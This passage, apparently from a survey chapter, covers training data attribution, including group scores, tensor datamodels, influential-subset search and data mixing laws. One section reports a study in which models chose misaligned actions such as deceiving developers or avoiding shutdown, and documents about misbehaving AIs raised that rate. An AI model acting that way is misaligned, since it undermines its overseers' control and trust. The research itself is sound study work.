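Two scores from game theory deal with this by averaging a site's contribution over different combinations of the other sites. For the *Shapley value*, add the $d$ sites one at a time in a random order and take the average change in $v$ when site $i$ arrives. For the *Banzhaf value*, take the average change from adding site $i$ to every possible subset of the others, with equal weight on each subset:

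$$\text{Shapley}_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i=\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Each of the three interchangeable sites makes a difference only if it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. It makes a difference to only one of the four subsets of the other two sites, the empty one, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. When the answer requires two sites, each makes a difference only if the other is already there. This is true in half of the orders and half of the subsets, so each site's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1/2.

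| | Three interchangeable sites | Two sites that are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one site | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single-site losses | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each site (sum) | 1/3 (1) | 1/2 (1) |
| Banzhaf value of each site (sum) | 1/4 (3/4) | 1/2 (1) |
| Actual loss from removing all the sites | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values always sum to the difference between training on everything and training on nothing. This makes them a reasonable way to divide credit, but they can't predict the effect of every removal. Adding up the scores predicts that removing two of the three interchangeable sites loses two thirds of an answer, when in fact nothing is lost. Removing one of the two needed sites loses the whole answer, but the scores predict a loss of only half. Any other set of fixed scores has the same problem, because a site's contribution depends on what else is in the training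 data.

### Why the size of the subsets matters

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* connects these scores through a single curve. Let $g_i(t)$ be the expected contribution of site $i$ when each of the other sites is present with probability $t$. This is $(1-t)^2$ for an interchangeable site, the chance that both alternatives are missing, and $t$ for a needed site, the chance that the other needed site is present. The curve equals the site's contribution to the full dataset at $t=1$ and its Banzhaf value at $t=1/2$, and the curve's average from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value.

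A linear datamodel measures the same curve at one subset size. If each site enters a subset independently with probability $p$, least squares recovers $g_i(p)$, given enough runs. For an interchangeable site, the coefficient falls from 0.81 when subsets contain 10% of the data to 0.06 when they contain 75%. For a needed site, it rises from 0.10 to 0.75 over the same range. An analyst who fits only one subset size could therefore miss an important site.

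Ilyas and colleagues explain the same effect with a photograph of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets nearly always contain enough similar planes, so the regression gives no single plane much weight, even if the planes matter a lot together. Small subsets sometimes contain hardly any similar planes, and the regression then divides the effect among those planes. For one test photograph, the datamodel fitted to 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that the one fitted to 50% subsets missed. Small subsets are worse for an unusual photograph that depends on a few training examples, because the regression spreads the effect of those examples over many irrelevant ones.

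### Interaction degree

One remedy is to let the regression include products of indicators. The answer that requires two facts is then exactly $z_1z_2$, which equals 1 only when both sites are present. The three interchangeable sites give

$$z_1+z_2+z_3-z_1z_2-z_1z_3-z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3$$

The *interaction degree* of such a formula is the largest number of sources multiplied together in one term. It is two for the needed sites and three for the interchangeable ones. A linear datamodel has degree one. A quadratic datamodel, which includes products of pairs, can represent the formula for the needed sites exactly, but not the one for the interchangeable sites.

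Raising the degree quickly becomes impractical. With 24 sources, a linear datamodel has 25 coefficients, a quadratic one has 301 and a cubic one has 2,325. Including every possible product requires nearly 17 million coefficients, and each training run supplies only one observation.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) avoids listing the products. Its *kernel datamodel* predicts the result for a new subset from the results for similar subsets. Subsets count as less similar the more sources they differ in. The prediction error was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on arithmetic tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 for a linear fit. The method assumes that similar subsets lead to similar behaviour, which isn't true when removing the last source of an answer makes the model lose it.

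Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by using a pretrained model's gradients to approximate the outcome for each subset. The average error was between 0.4% and 2.4% in four settings, but the approximation depends on the parameters staying close to their pretrained values. They also report that the kernel's scores correlated 25% better with leave-one-out effects than earlier methods' scores did. Leave-one-out effects are a strange test for a method designed to capture interactions, because they are all zero for interchangeable sources.

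The choice of method matters much less when there are almost no interactions. Zhang and colleagues proved that linear datamodel coefficients approximately equal influence functions in this case. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 in a small classifier that met this condition.

### Tensor rank

A function can have a high interaction degree and still be simple. If an answer requires all 24 sources, the function is the single product $z_1z_2\cdots z_{24}$, which has the highest possible degree but takes one line to write. *Tensor rank* measures this other kind of simplicity. Imagine a table with the outcome for every possible subset, which has $2^d$ entries for $d$ sources. A table with two entries along each of $d$ directions is a *tensor*, and its rank is the smallest number $R$ of products needed to write it as

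$$v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ \prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(a_{rj}+b_{rj}z_j\big)$$

The formula for the two needed facts has rank one. The formula for the three interchangeable sites has rank two, because it simplifies to $1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)$, a constant minus one product. A datamodel of this form with $d$ sources and rank $R$ has $2dR$ parameters to fit, or 192 for 24 sources and rank four.

A *tensor train*, another compact form, multiplies together one small matrix per source in a fixed order. Each matrix's entries depend on whether its source is present. The size of the matrices limits how much information passes from earlier sources to later ones. For three interchangeable sites, two-by-two matrices are enough, because the only information to pass on is whether any of the sites has appeared yet. The order matters because interleaving many sets of interchangeable sources requires larger matrices.

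*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, from October 2026, fits both forms to the results of training runs. This amounts to filling in a huge table from a few of its entries, assuming the table has low rank.

### The 24-group reasoning task

The main experiment used an arithmetic task in which each relation adds a fixed number, wrapping around at 31. Each question gives a starting number and three relations for the model to apply in turn, for example going from 2 to 6 to 13 to 16. In each of the ten sequences of relations, two relations came from removable groups of training data, with three interchangeable groups for each relation. The third came from background data that every model saw. A correct answer therefore required at least one group from each of two trios, which combines redundancy with complementarity. In the ideal case, the function that maps the included groups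 to correctness has an interaction degree of six but a rank of only four.

Each run trained a small transformer from scratch on a random subset of the 24 groups, then measured the log probability of the correct final answer. The table gives the squared error on 256 new subsets, scaled so that always predicting the average scores 1. The last column gives the typical error, in nats, in predicting what happens when all three groups for one relation are removed from the full dataset. One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

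| Datamodel | Error after 512 subsets | Error after 1,024 subsets | Joint removal, after 1,024 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Tensor, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

Both tensor models were more accurate with 512 subsets than any other model was with 1,024. At 1,024 subsets (about 0.006% of all possible subsets), the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear model's. Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear model, so its error came from its linear form rather than a shortage of data.

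The joint removals were harder to predict, with a typical error of 1.4 nats, or a factor of four in the probability of the right answer. The cubic model had about half the linear model's error on random subsets but did worse than the linear model on joint removals. One likely reason is that the random subsets contained about 12 groups, while a joint removal leaves 21, so the models had to extrapolate.

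This task suits tensor models unusually well because its ideal function has a low rank by design. The tensor train also benefited from information that is seldom available for real data, since one of the candidate orders for its groups was based on which groups taught which relation. A tree-shaped tensor model did worse than the linear one, with an error of 0.766, so a tensor structure alone doesn't guarantee good predictions.

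The gains were smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. In a test of factual associations, each run fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on a different selection of examples about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in new outcomes, and a single tensor model explained 66.8%. This difference is about as large as the variation between data splits. Averaging several tensor models raised the figure to 73.4%, but the comparison did not include averaged versions of the simpler models. In a news classification task, the tensor train gave the most accurate Shapley and Banzhaf values after 128 runs, but quadratic, cubic and kernel models did better overall across the full range of numbers of runs.

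Better predictions don't always lead to better choices of data. With 1,024 subsets of the 24 groups, the tensor train's top recommendation contained everything needed for eight of the ten sequences, while the cubic and kernel models' top recommendations did so for all ten. In a 12-group version with two suppliers for each relation, choosing data by exact leave-one-out effects was about as bad as choosing at random, because every effect was zero.

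### Learning from past retraining with AirRep

Hundreds of training runs are practical for a small transformer but not for a large language model. One way to reduce the computation is to do the runs once and learn something from them that applies to new data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, do this with a method called AirRep. They fine-tuned a language model with 500 million parameters on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each, and measured the loss of every resulting model on held-out examples. They then trained an *encoder*, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that its scores ranked the subsets by their measured effects.

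Write $s_i$ for the similarity between the encodings of a test example and training example $i$. The score of a group is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_j e^{|s_j|}}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1 and favour the examples with the strongest positive or negative similarity. The score is therefore a weighted average, so adding a second copy of the only example in a group leaves it unchanged. This handles redundancy better than summing scores does. However, an average can't exceed its largest member, so the score can't reflect complementarity, as when two facts are useless separately but decisive together.

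On four fine-tuning datasets, AirRep had an average linear datamodeling score of 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. Without the weighting it scored 0.20, so much of its advantage came from how it combined examples. An encoder trained on the 500-million-parameter model roughly matched the best gradient-based methods when applied to larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters. If the encoder is retrained for a new task, AirRep takes less computing time than a gradient-based method of similar accuracy after about 475,000 examples, even counting the initial training runs.

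Sun and colleagues tested AirRep only on fine-tuning. The encoder can also learn only from the kinds of data in its training runs. AirRep did worse than the general-purpose encoder it started from at matching safe and unsafe conversations with training examples of the same kind, probably because its own training data contained no harmful text.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness of AirRep, found by fine-tuning models on text that included leaked mathematics problems. AirRep found the leaked copy for 90% of the problems the models had memorised, but also for 94% of those they had not. It was mostly detecting matching text, which is useful for finding duplicates but is little help in identifying what changed the model.

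### Simulating the subsets with STRIDE

Dagli and colleagues' own method, STRIDE, needs no retrained models. It assigns each training example to several subsets and learns a small add-on for each subset. The add-on takes the activations at one layer of the original model as input and shifts the model's output. Each add-on is trained to improve predictions on its subset, with a penalty for changing predictions on other examples.

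To explain an answer, STRIDE applies each add-on in turn and records how much the loss on that answer falls. Let $y$ be the list of these changes, $M$ the table showing which examples are in which subsets, and $w$ the unknown influences of the individual examples. STRIDE finds the $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-Mw\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

There are far more examples than subsets, so many different lists of influences fit the measurements equally well. The second term selects one in which most influences are zero. If only $k$ of the $n$ examples matter, and the subsets overlap in a suitable way, the number of measurements needed grows as $k\log(n/k)$. Dagli and colleagues' largest experiment had 11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets. For 50 influential examples, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 617, but this leaves out a constant multiplier, so it doesn't prove that 1,000 subsets were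 enough.

STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling scores in the comparison on pretrained models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, but the scores were still low, at 0.16 to 0.18. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, compared with an estimated 116 hours for AirRep. In fine-tuning, STRIDE did better than AirRep on two datasets and worse on two.

The method assumes that influence is sparse and additive. Influence is not sparse when an answer draws a little on thousands of documents, and it is not additive for either the interchangeable or the needed websites. A further penalty during training pushes the add-ons towards additive effects, so STRIDE cannot reveal interactions. The add-ons also imitate extra training on a subset, which is different from training without it. The evidence that they predict real removals is the datamodeling score, which comes from random subsets.

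### Using small models to predict large ones

Another way to save computation is to do the training runs on a small *proxy model* and apply the results to a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and comparing their losses on six test sets. Ranking the datasets by the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally gave much the same order as using the largest model, which had 760 million parameters and took 175 times more computation to train. This was true even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The choice of training data still affected their losses, though not their accuracy.

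The agreement weakened for models with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less computation. They still tracked the large model on four test sets but tracked it poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual and reading questions. Even with larger proxies, agreement was much less consistent on individual SQuAD questions than on average loss. Each correlation is also based on only ten points, one per dataset.

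Datamodels also transferred between model sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated linear coefficients from image classifiers of different widths, using the gradient-based TRAK method instead of repeated retraining, and tested them on the largest classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the coefficients came from a classifier 1,000 times smaller. But 0.21 is already low, and a more accurate method might lose more in the transfer.

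The proxy's size mattered more for choosing pretraining data. Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels from proxies with 125 to 760 million parameters to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy led to much better results than random selection, but the benefit started to shrink once the computation used to train the proxy fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

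## Finding a small group of examples that decides a result

Estimating a group effect presupposes that someone has already chosen the group. Often nobody has, and the question is whether any small group decides the result. One version of the search fixes a size $k$ and looks for the group of at most $k$ examples whose removal changes the measurement most:

$$\max_{|S|\le k}\ \big[m(\theta_{-S})-m(\theta)\big]$$

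Another approach is to find the smallest group of examples whose removal reverses a conclusion, such as the sign of an effect or the class a model assigns to a photograph.

If effects are additive, taking the $k$ examples with the highest positive scores is enough to find the best group. When examples interact, the best pair need not include the best single example, so the only sure method is to try every group. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate that trying every group of four from 400 data points would take over 33 years if each group took one second.

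### A robustness check for published findings

Broderick and colleagues designed a faster check for economics, where the model is often a small regression and the measurement is the estimated effect of a policy. It has three steps:

1. Run the analysis once and compute every data point's influence on the estimate.
2. Sort the points by the change that their removal should cause, and add up the changes from the top until the total is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
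3. Remove those points and run the analysis again.

If the conclusion reverses in step 3, the group is decisive, even if the scores were rough. If it doesn't reverse, another group may still be decisive.

One of their examples is a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) that covered 16,561 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to lower business profit by $4.55 every two weeks. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, was 5.88, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The scores predicted that removing one particular household would raise the estimate by 4.95. When Broderick and colleagues removed it, the estimate became +0.40. Without 15 households, it became +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain. They found similar sensitivity in some of the six other microcredit trials they checked:

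| Trial | Households removed to reverse the sign | Households removed for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Ethiopia | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Morocco | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |
| Bosnia | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Mongolia | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |

None of the seven original estimates was statistically significant, so their fragile signs are not very surprising. But precise estimates can be fragile too. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, coverage raised the share of people who said their health was not poor by 9.9 percentage points, over five times the standard error. Removing 155 people, or 0.66% of the sample, reversed the sign of the estimate.

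This can happen because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the effect of removing a fixed share of the data does not. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the influence scores after each is multiplied by the number of data points $n$. The standard error is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The predicted effect of removing the most influential share $\alpha$ of the data is $\sigma T_\alpha$, where $T_\alpha$ depends on the shape of the scores' distribution and is at most $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. For normally distributed scores and a share of 1%, $T_\alpha$ is 0.0266. An estimate is significant if it exceeds $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, and this threshold falls below $0.0266\,\sigma$ once $n$ passes about 5,400. Beyond that size, removing 1% of the data can reverse some significant results even if the model is exactly right and no data point is unusual.

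### Flipping an image classifier's predictions

A neural network's prediction can also depend on a small group of training examples. Ilyas and colleagues define the *data support* of a test photograph as the smallest group of training photographs whose removal makes newly trained classifiers misclassify the test photograph on average. To estimate its size, they removed the 10 training photographs with the largest datamodel coefficients, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retraining each time. They interpolated to find how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe.

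They did this for 300 test photographs from CIFAR-10. For about half of them, the estimated support was 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training photographs, and for a fifth it was under 40. With the best alternative scoring method, flipping a fifth of the predictions required removing over 600 training photographs for each. Retraining confirmed the datamodel estimates for over 90% of the test photographs. The confirmed sizes are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller groups.

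This search also picks examples from the top of a ranking. Its advantage probably comes partly from the random subsets used to estimate the datamodel coefficients. These subsets leave out some near-duplicates, so a redundant example can still score highly.

### Masking

Scores computed on the full dataset can miss a decisive group because removing any one member changes little while the others remain. Statisticians call this *masking*. Suppose a model fits a straight line through the origin. Ten points lie on the line $y=-x$, each at $x=1$ or $x=-1$, and two more points both lie at (10, 10). The best slope is 0.905. Removing one of the distant points lowers it only to 0.818, because the other keeps the slope high. The two effects add up to −0.17, which suggests the slope would stay positive without either point, but removing both lowers it to −1.

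Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, show that masking can make the search fail even when someone reruns the analysis. They generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and a distant cluster of ten, which together gave a slope of 0.52. Removing the cluster changed the slope to −0.99. They then looked for the ten most influential points by summing influence scores and by summing leave-one-out effects. Both methods selected a mixture of cluster points and ordinary ones, and removing those did not reverse the sign. The same happened with real data on the activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells. Removing 172 cells was enough to reverse the association, but neither method found a group that did so, even with a limit of 656 cells.

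Influence scores can also miss a single extreme point. Such a point pulls the fitted line so close to itself that its prediction error, and therefore its score, almost vanishes. In another simulation by Huang and colleagues, one point far from 1,000 others changed the slope from about −1 to about 1, yet an ordinary point had a higher score. Computing exact leave-one-out effects solves this problem but not masking.

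### Recomputing the scores after each removal

A simple remedy is to remove the top-scoring example, refit the model, recompute every score and repeat. In the example with two distant points, removing the first changes the slope by −0.087. Removing the second then changes it by −1.818, so the second point's influence is visible in the recomputed scores.

This greedy search, run with exact leave-one-out effects, was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It took 76 seconds on 75,000 points with 50 variables, compared with 0.05 seconds for ranking the points once. That is practical for a regression, but a neural network needs retraining after every removal.

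Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, explain which failures the remedy repairs. They prove that ranking once can fail in linear regression even when every leave-one-out effect is exact. One cause is *amplification*, as with the two distant points. If an example has $c$ identical copies, each with leverage $h$, removing them all has

$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. This ratio always exceeds $c$, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. For the two distant points it is 22.

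The other cause is *cancellation*. Removing either of two examples may raise the measurement, while removing both raises it less than removing just one of them. Recomputing the scores fixes this, because the second example's score turns negative after the first is removed. Hu and colleagues prove that greedy search with recomputed scores finds the best pair if that pair includes the most influential single example. They do not prove this for larger groups.

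Amplification can violate that condition. If an unrelated example has the largest effect on its own, the greedy search removes it first and can't put it back, even if removing a pair of copies would have had a larger joint effect. Complete redundancy, as with the three interchangeable websites, is even harder to handle because the first round of scores gives no reason to choose any of them.

A general guarantee therefore looks unlikely. Greedy search is certain to achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value when each example adds less as the group grows. This property is called *submodularity*, and amplification is its opposite. In practice, though, Huang and colleagues found that the exact greedy search failed only on deliberately contrived data. Hu and colleagues tested a linear regression, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and found that at every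 group size they tried, recomputing beat ranking only once.

### Scoring a group by the information it carries

The method in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* replaces the change in the measurement with a change in uncertainty. The score of a group is the rise in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, about the model's output $f_*$ on a test input when the group is missing from the data $\mathcal D$:

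$$\mathcal H[f_*\mid \mathcal D\setminus S]-\mathcal H[f_*\mid \mathcal D]=\frac12\log\frac{\text{variance of } f_* \text{ without } S}{\text{variance of } f_* \text{ with all the data}}$$

A trained network gives one output with no variance, so the method uses a *Gaussian process* in its place, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Two inputs count as similar if the gradients of the network's output on them point the same way. The variance depends on the inputs but not their labels, so we cannot tell from the score whether an example made the prediction better or worse.

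A faster version measures how much the group alone would reduce the uncertainty, and builds the group one example at a time. It first picks the training example $x$ with the largest $(\phi_x^\top\phi_*)^2$, where $\phi_*$ and $\phi_x$ are compressed gradients of the output on the test input and on $x$. It then shrinks the part of $\phi_*$ that the chosen example explains, and searches again with the reduced $\phi_*$.

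Suppose $\phi_*=(2,1)$, two copies of one example have $\phi_x=(1,0)$, and a third example has $\phi_x=(0,1)$. The initial scores are 4, 4 and 1, so picking the top two from a single ranking would select both copies. If the assumed noise variance is 0.25, choosing one copy leaves a remainder of $(0.4, 1)$. The second copy now scores 0.16 and the third example still scores 1, so the method picks the third example next.

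How much the method discounts duplicates depends on the assumed noise. The faster version agrees with the original score when the noise is very large, which is the argument for using it, but in that limit both scores become sums of separate squared similarities, which count duplicates in full. The paper also claims the $1-1/e$ guarantee for the faster version, arguing that information gain is submodular, but information gain isn't submodular in general. For instance, if one example measures the sum of two unknown quantities and another measures only the second quantity, the latter example is useless alone for learning the first quantity but valuable when combined with the other example.

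In a test with a known answer, 50 training photographs in each class carried a small pattern and a wrong label, which taught the network to misclassify any photograph with that pattern. The original score retrieved essentially all 50 relevant photographs and the faster version 97%, compared with 6% for a standard influence estimate. However, comparing the network's internal features retrieved 98.5%, so the test provides little evidence about the value of handling redundancy. When the researchers removed the selected examples and retrained, the method flipped more predictions than the alternatives on small pictures of clothing. It only slightly outperformed TRAK on CIFAR-10, and influence functions did better on a language task when the groups were small.

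### What a decisive group shows

If removing a few examples reverses a conclusion, the conclusion depends on having those examples in the data, so it should be applied cautiously to a slightly different population, where such cases might be rarer. Broderick and colleagues recommend treating these findings as less general, not discarding them. The test also measures a worst case, because it involves searching an enormous number of groups for the one whose removal most undermines the conclusion. Removing the same number of examples at random would usually change the result much less.

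A decisive group is not evidence of bad data, and excluding extreme values doesn't reliably make a result less sensitive to a few examples. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption, but removing three more households made the estimated effect on ineligible neighbours lose statistical significance.

According to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026), decisive groups can reveal contamination, duplicated records, unstable estimates or dependence on a subgroup. Inspecting the examples is necessary to tell these apart, but it may not be enough. Huang and colleagues found that removing one bird from measurements of about 130 saltmarsh sparrows reversed the estimated association with head length. The bird might belong to another species, its record might contain a typing error, or the record might be correct.

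In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the training photographs with the largest positive coefficients mostly resembled the test photograph and belonged to the same class. Removing them made the classifier mislabel the test photograph because they had pushed it towards the correct class.

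## Measuring the effect of whole data sources and mixtures

Language model developers mostly make decisions about whole data sources, such as whether to include a kind of web page or how much code to add. The most direct way to measure a source's effect is to train two models from scratch, one with the source and one without, keeping everything else the same. This comparison requires no influence formula and includes every interaction among the documents in the source. But pretraining is expensive, so researchers can afford only a few comparisons, often with one seed each.

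### Training without a category of text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data can keep a language model ignorant of a dangerous subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that someone could misuse to make weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

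Both models then answered questions about facts related to biological weapons. When the filtered model rated each possible answer without seeing the others, it did no better than chance. It also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, but that format is a less reliable test of knowledge, since always picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time in the original question set. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The filtered models also substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use the facts when the prompt supplied them.

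Pointwise scores are poorly suited to finding an effect like this, because many of the removed documents probably repeat the same facts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a similar design to study behaviour instead of knowledge, testing whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model acts when told it is an AI. Each of their 4,174 test questions offered a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. For one 6.9-billion-parameter model, they filtered out most text about AI, which removed 9.30% of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to replace it. They trained two more models on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which described AIs choosing the misaligned action for one model and the acceptable action for the other. The test questions were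 in two sets, and the synthetic documents matched the situations in only one of them.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding about 5.5 billion tokens about well-behaved AIs changed the model's choices far more than removing roughly 50 billion tokens of existing text, so no single number can describe the effect of text about AI. The filter used to remove text also caught neutral discussion, so its effect doesn't show that stories about misbehaving AIs caused the misaligned choices. Adding such stories raised the misalignment rate on only one set of questions. After further training for helpfulness and safety, the model trained on these stories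 made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model.

The effect on other abilities was small. The average score on seven standard tests was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.48 for the filtered one and 0.45 for the one with added documents about well-behaved AIs. Each model was trained only once, and the error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across seeds. Chance could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, but is much less likely to explain the fall to 9%.

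O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not against general tendencies such as toxicity. They cite two studies in which filtering out harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to trick.

Both experiments replaced the removed text with other text to keep the number of tokens fixed, so they measured the effect of replacing a mixture rather than only removing text.

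### Data mixing laws

Comparing two models tests only two mixtures. A *data mixing law* is a formula, fitted to the results of several training runs, that predicts the loss for any mixture of the same sources. It resembles a datamodel, except that its inputs are proportions instead of lists of included examples. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, which first appeared in 2024, proposed an exponential form:

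$$L_i(w)=c_i+k_i\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}w_j\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on test text of type $i$, and $w_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the training data. The constant $c_i$ is a floor, $k_i$ sets the scale, and a more negative $t_{ij}$ means that source $j$ is more useful for text of type $i$.

Suppose we train small models on mixtures of web text and code and measure their loss on new code. Runs with 0%, 25% and 50% code give losses of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5. The second drop is half the first, which fits a curve with a floor of 1.0 where each additional 25 percentage points of code halves the loss above the floor. If this pattern holds, the loss with 75% code will be 1.25, which a fourth run could check.

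Since the shares must add up to 1, one source can grow only if another shrinks. Moving a small share $\delta$ from source $b$ to source $a$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\delta\,k_i\,(t_{ia}-t_{ib})\exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}w_j\Big)$$

The effect of a source therefore depends on which source it replaces and on the rest of the mixture.

*Aioli* (2024) tested the exponential form in six settings and found that it explained 99.1% of the variance in loss on average. Ye and colleagues used their law to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. After training on 100 billion tokens, the model performed about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

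However, the formula cannot describe two sources that together teach a skill better than either does alone. The sum in the exponent is a weighted average of the sources' coefficients, so for any one type of test text, the lowest predicted loss always comes from training on a single source. A mixture can have the lowest predicted loss only when the goal covers several types of text.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

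The exponential law describes one model size and one length of training, and *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that extending it to larger models takes additional runs. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ in the formula:

$$L=E+\frac{1}{\sum_j C_j w_j^{\gamma_j}}+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

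The last two terms shrink as the model and the training run grow, leaving the first two as a floor. Only the second term depends on the mixture. If the exponents $\gamma_j$ are below 1, the first small share of each source helps most, so a blend can beat any source alone. The best mixture is the same at every scale, because the mixture term contains neither $N$ nor $D$. In a second version, the *joint* law, $A$ and $B$ also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

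To fit the laws for language models, Shukor and colleagues trained models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 46 billion tokens from seven sources. They tried 20 to 60 mixtures at each model size, recorded the loss on each type of text, and searched for the constants that best reproduced those losses. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens with new mixtures.

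The first law's average error was 0.31% on a collection of web text, 1.17% on code and 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law reduced the error on Wikipedia to 2.09% but raised the error on code to 2.51%. These percentages make the laws look somewhat more accurate than they are, because each error is divided by the whole loss, including the part that no mixture can change. The test also used only one mixture at 7 billion parameters, so it couldn't show whether the laws rank mixtures correctly at that size.

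A more practical test was to train 7-billion-parameter models on the recommended mixtures. One mixture minimised the predicted loss on a small set of high-quality text from outside the sources. The model trained on it scored 37% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 30% for a model trained on equal shares of each source and 25% for one trained on the dataset's usual shares. In total, the small runs used to fit the laws took about four times as much computation as one large run, though Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough for a good fit.

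Some methods need a weaker assumption. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), RegMix relies only on the ranking of mixtures staying much the same from small models to large ones.

### When small sources have to repeat

Even the ranking can change if a source is small. Shukor and colleagues assume an endless supply of new text from every source, but the best sources often run out and have to be repeated. If a source contains $n$ tokens and makes up a share $w$ of a $T$-token run, the model sees each of its tokens $Tw/n$ times on average. With a 10% share, a source of 100 million tokens appears once in a run of a billion tokens but 16 times in a run of 16 billion. The short run therefore measures the source's value when its text is new, even though the model would mostly see repeated text from it in the long run.

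Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing web text with about 120 million tokens of either Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts. To fix it, they shrink the small source by the same factor as the run. A run with a sixteenth of the tokens then uses a sixteenth of that source, so the number of repetitions stays the same.

The error is the difference between the recommended share of web text and the best share in the full-length run. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, ordinary short runs with the Wikipedia articles gave an error of 85 percentage points. Matching the repetitions cut it to 10 points. With the medical abstracts, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

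For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, however, matching repetitions raised the error on the Wikipedia mixture from 25 points to 55. Extrapolating from ordinary runs of two lengths also reduced the largest model's error to 9 points, but the two lengths together used 19% of the full run's tokens. Matching repetitions is therefore most useful for larger models when there is only enough computing time for one short length.

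### Shared skills and competition for capacity

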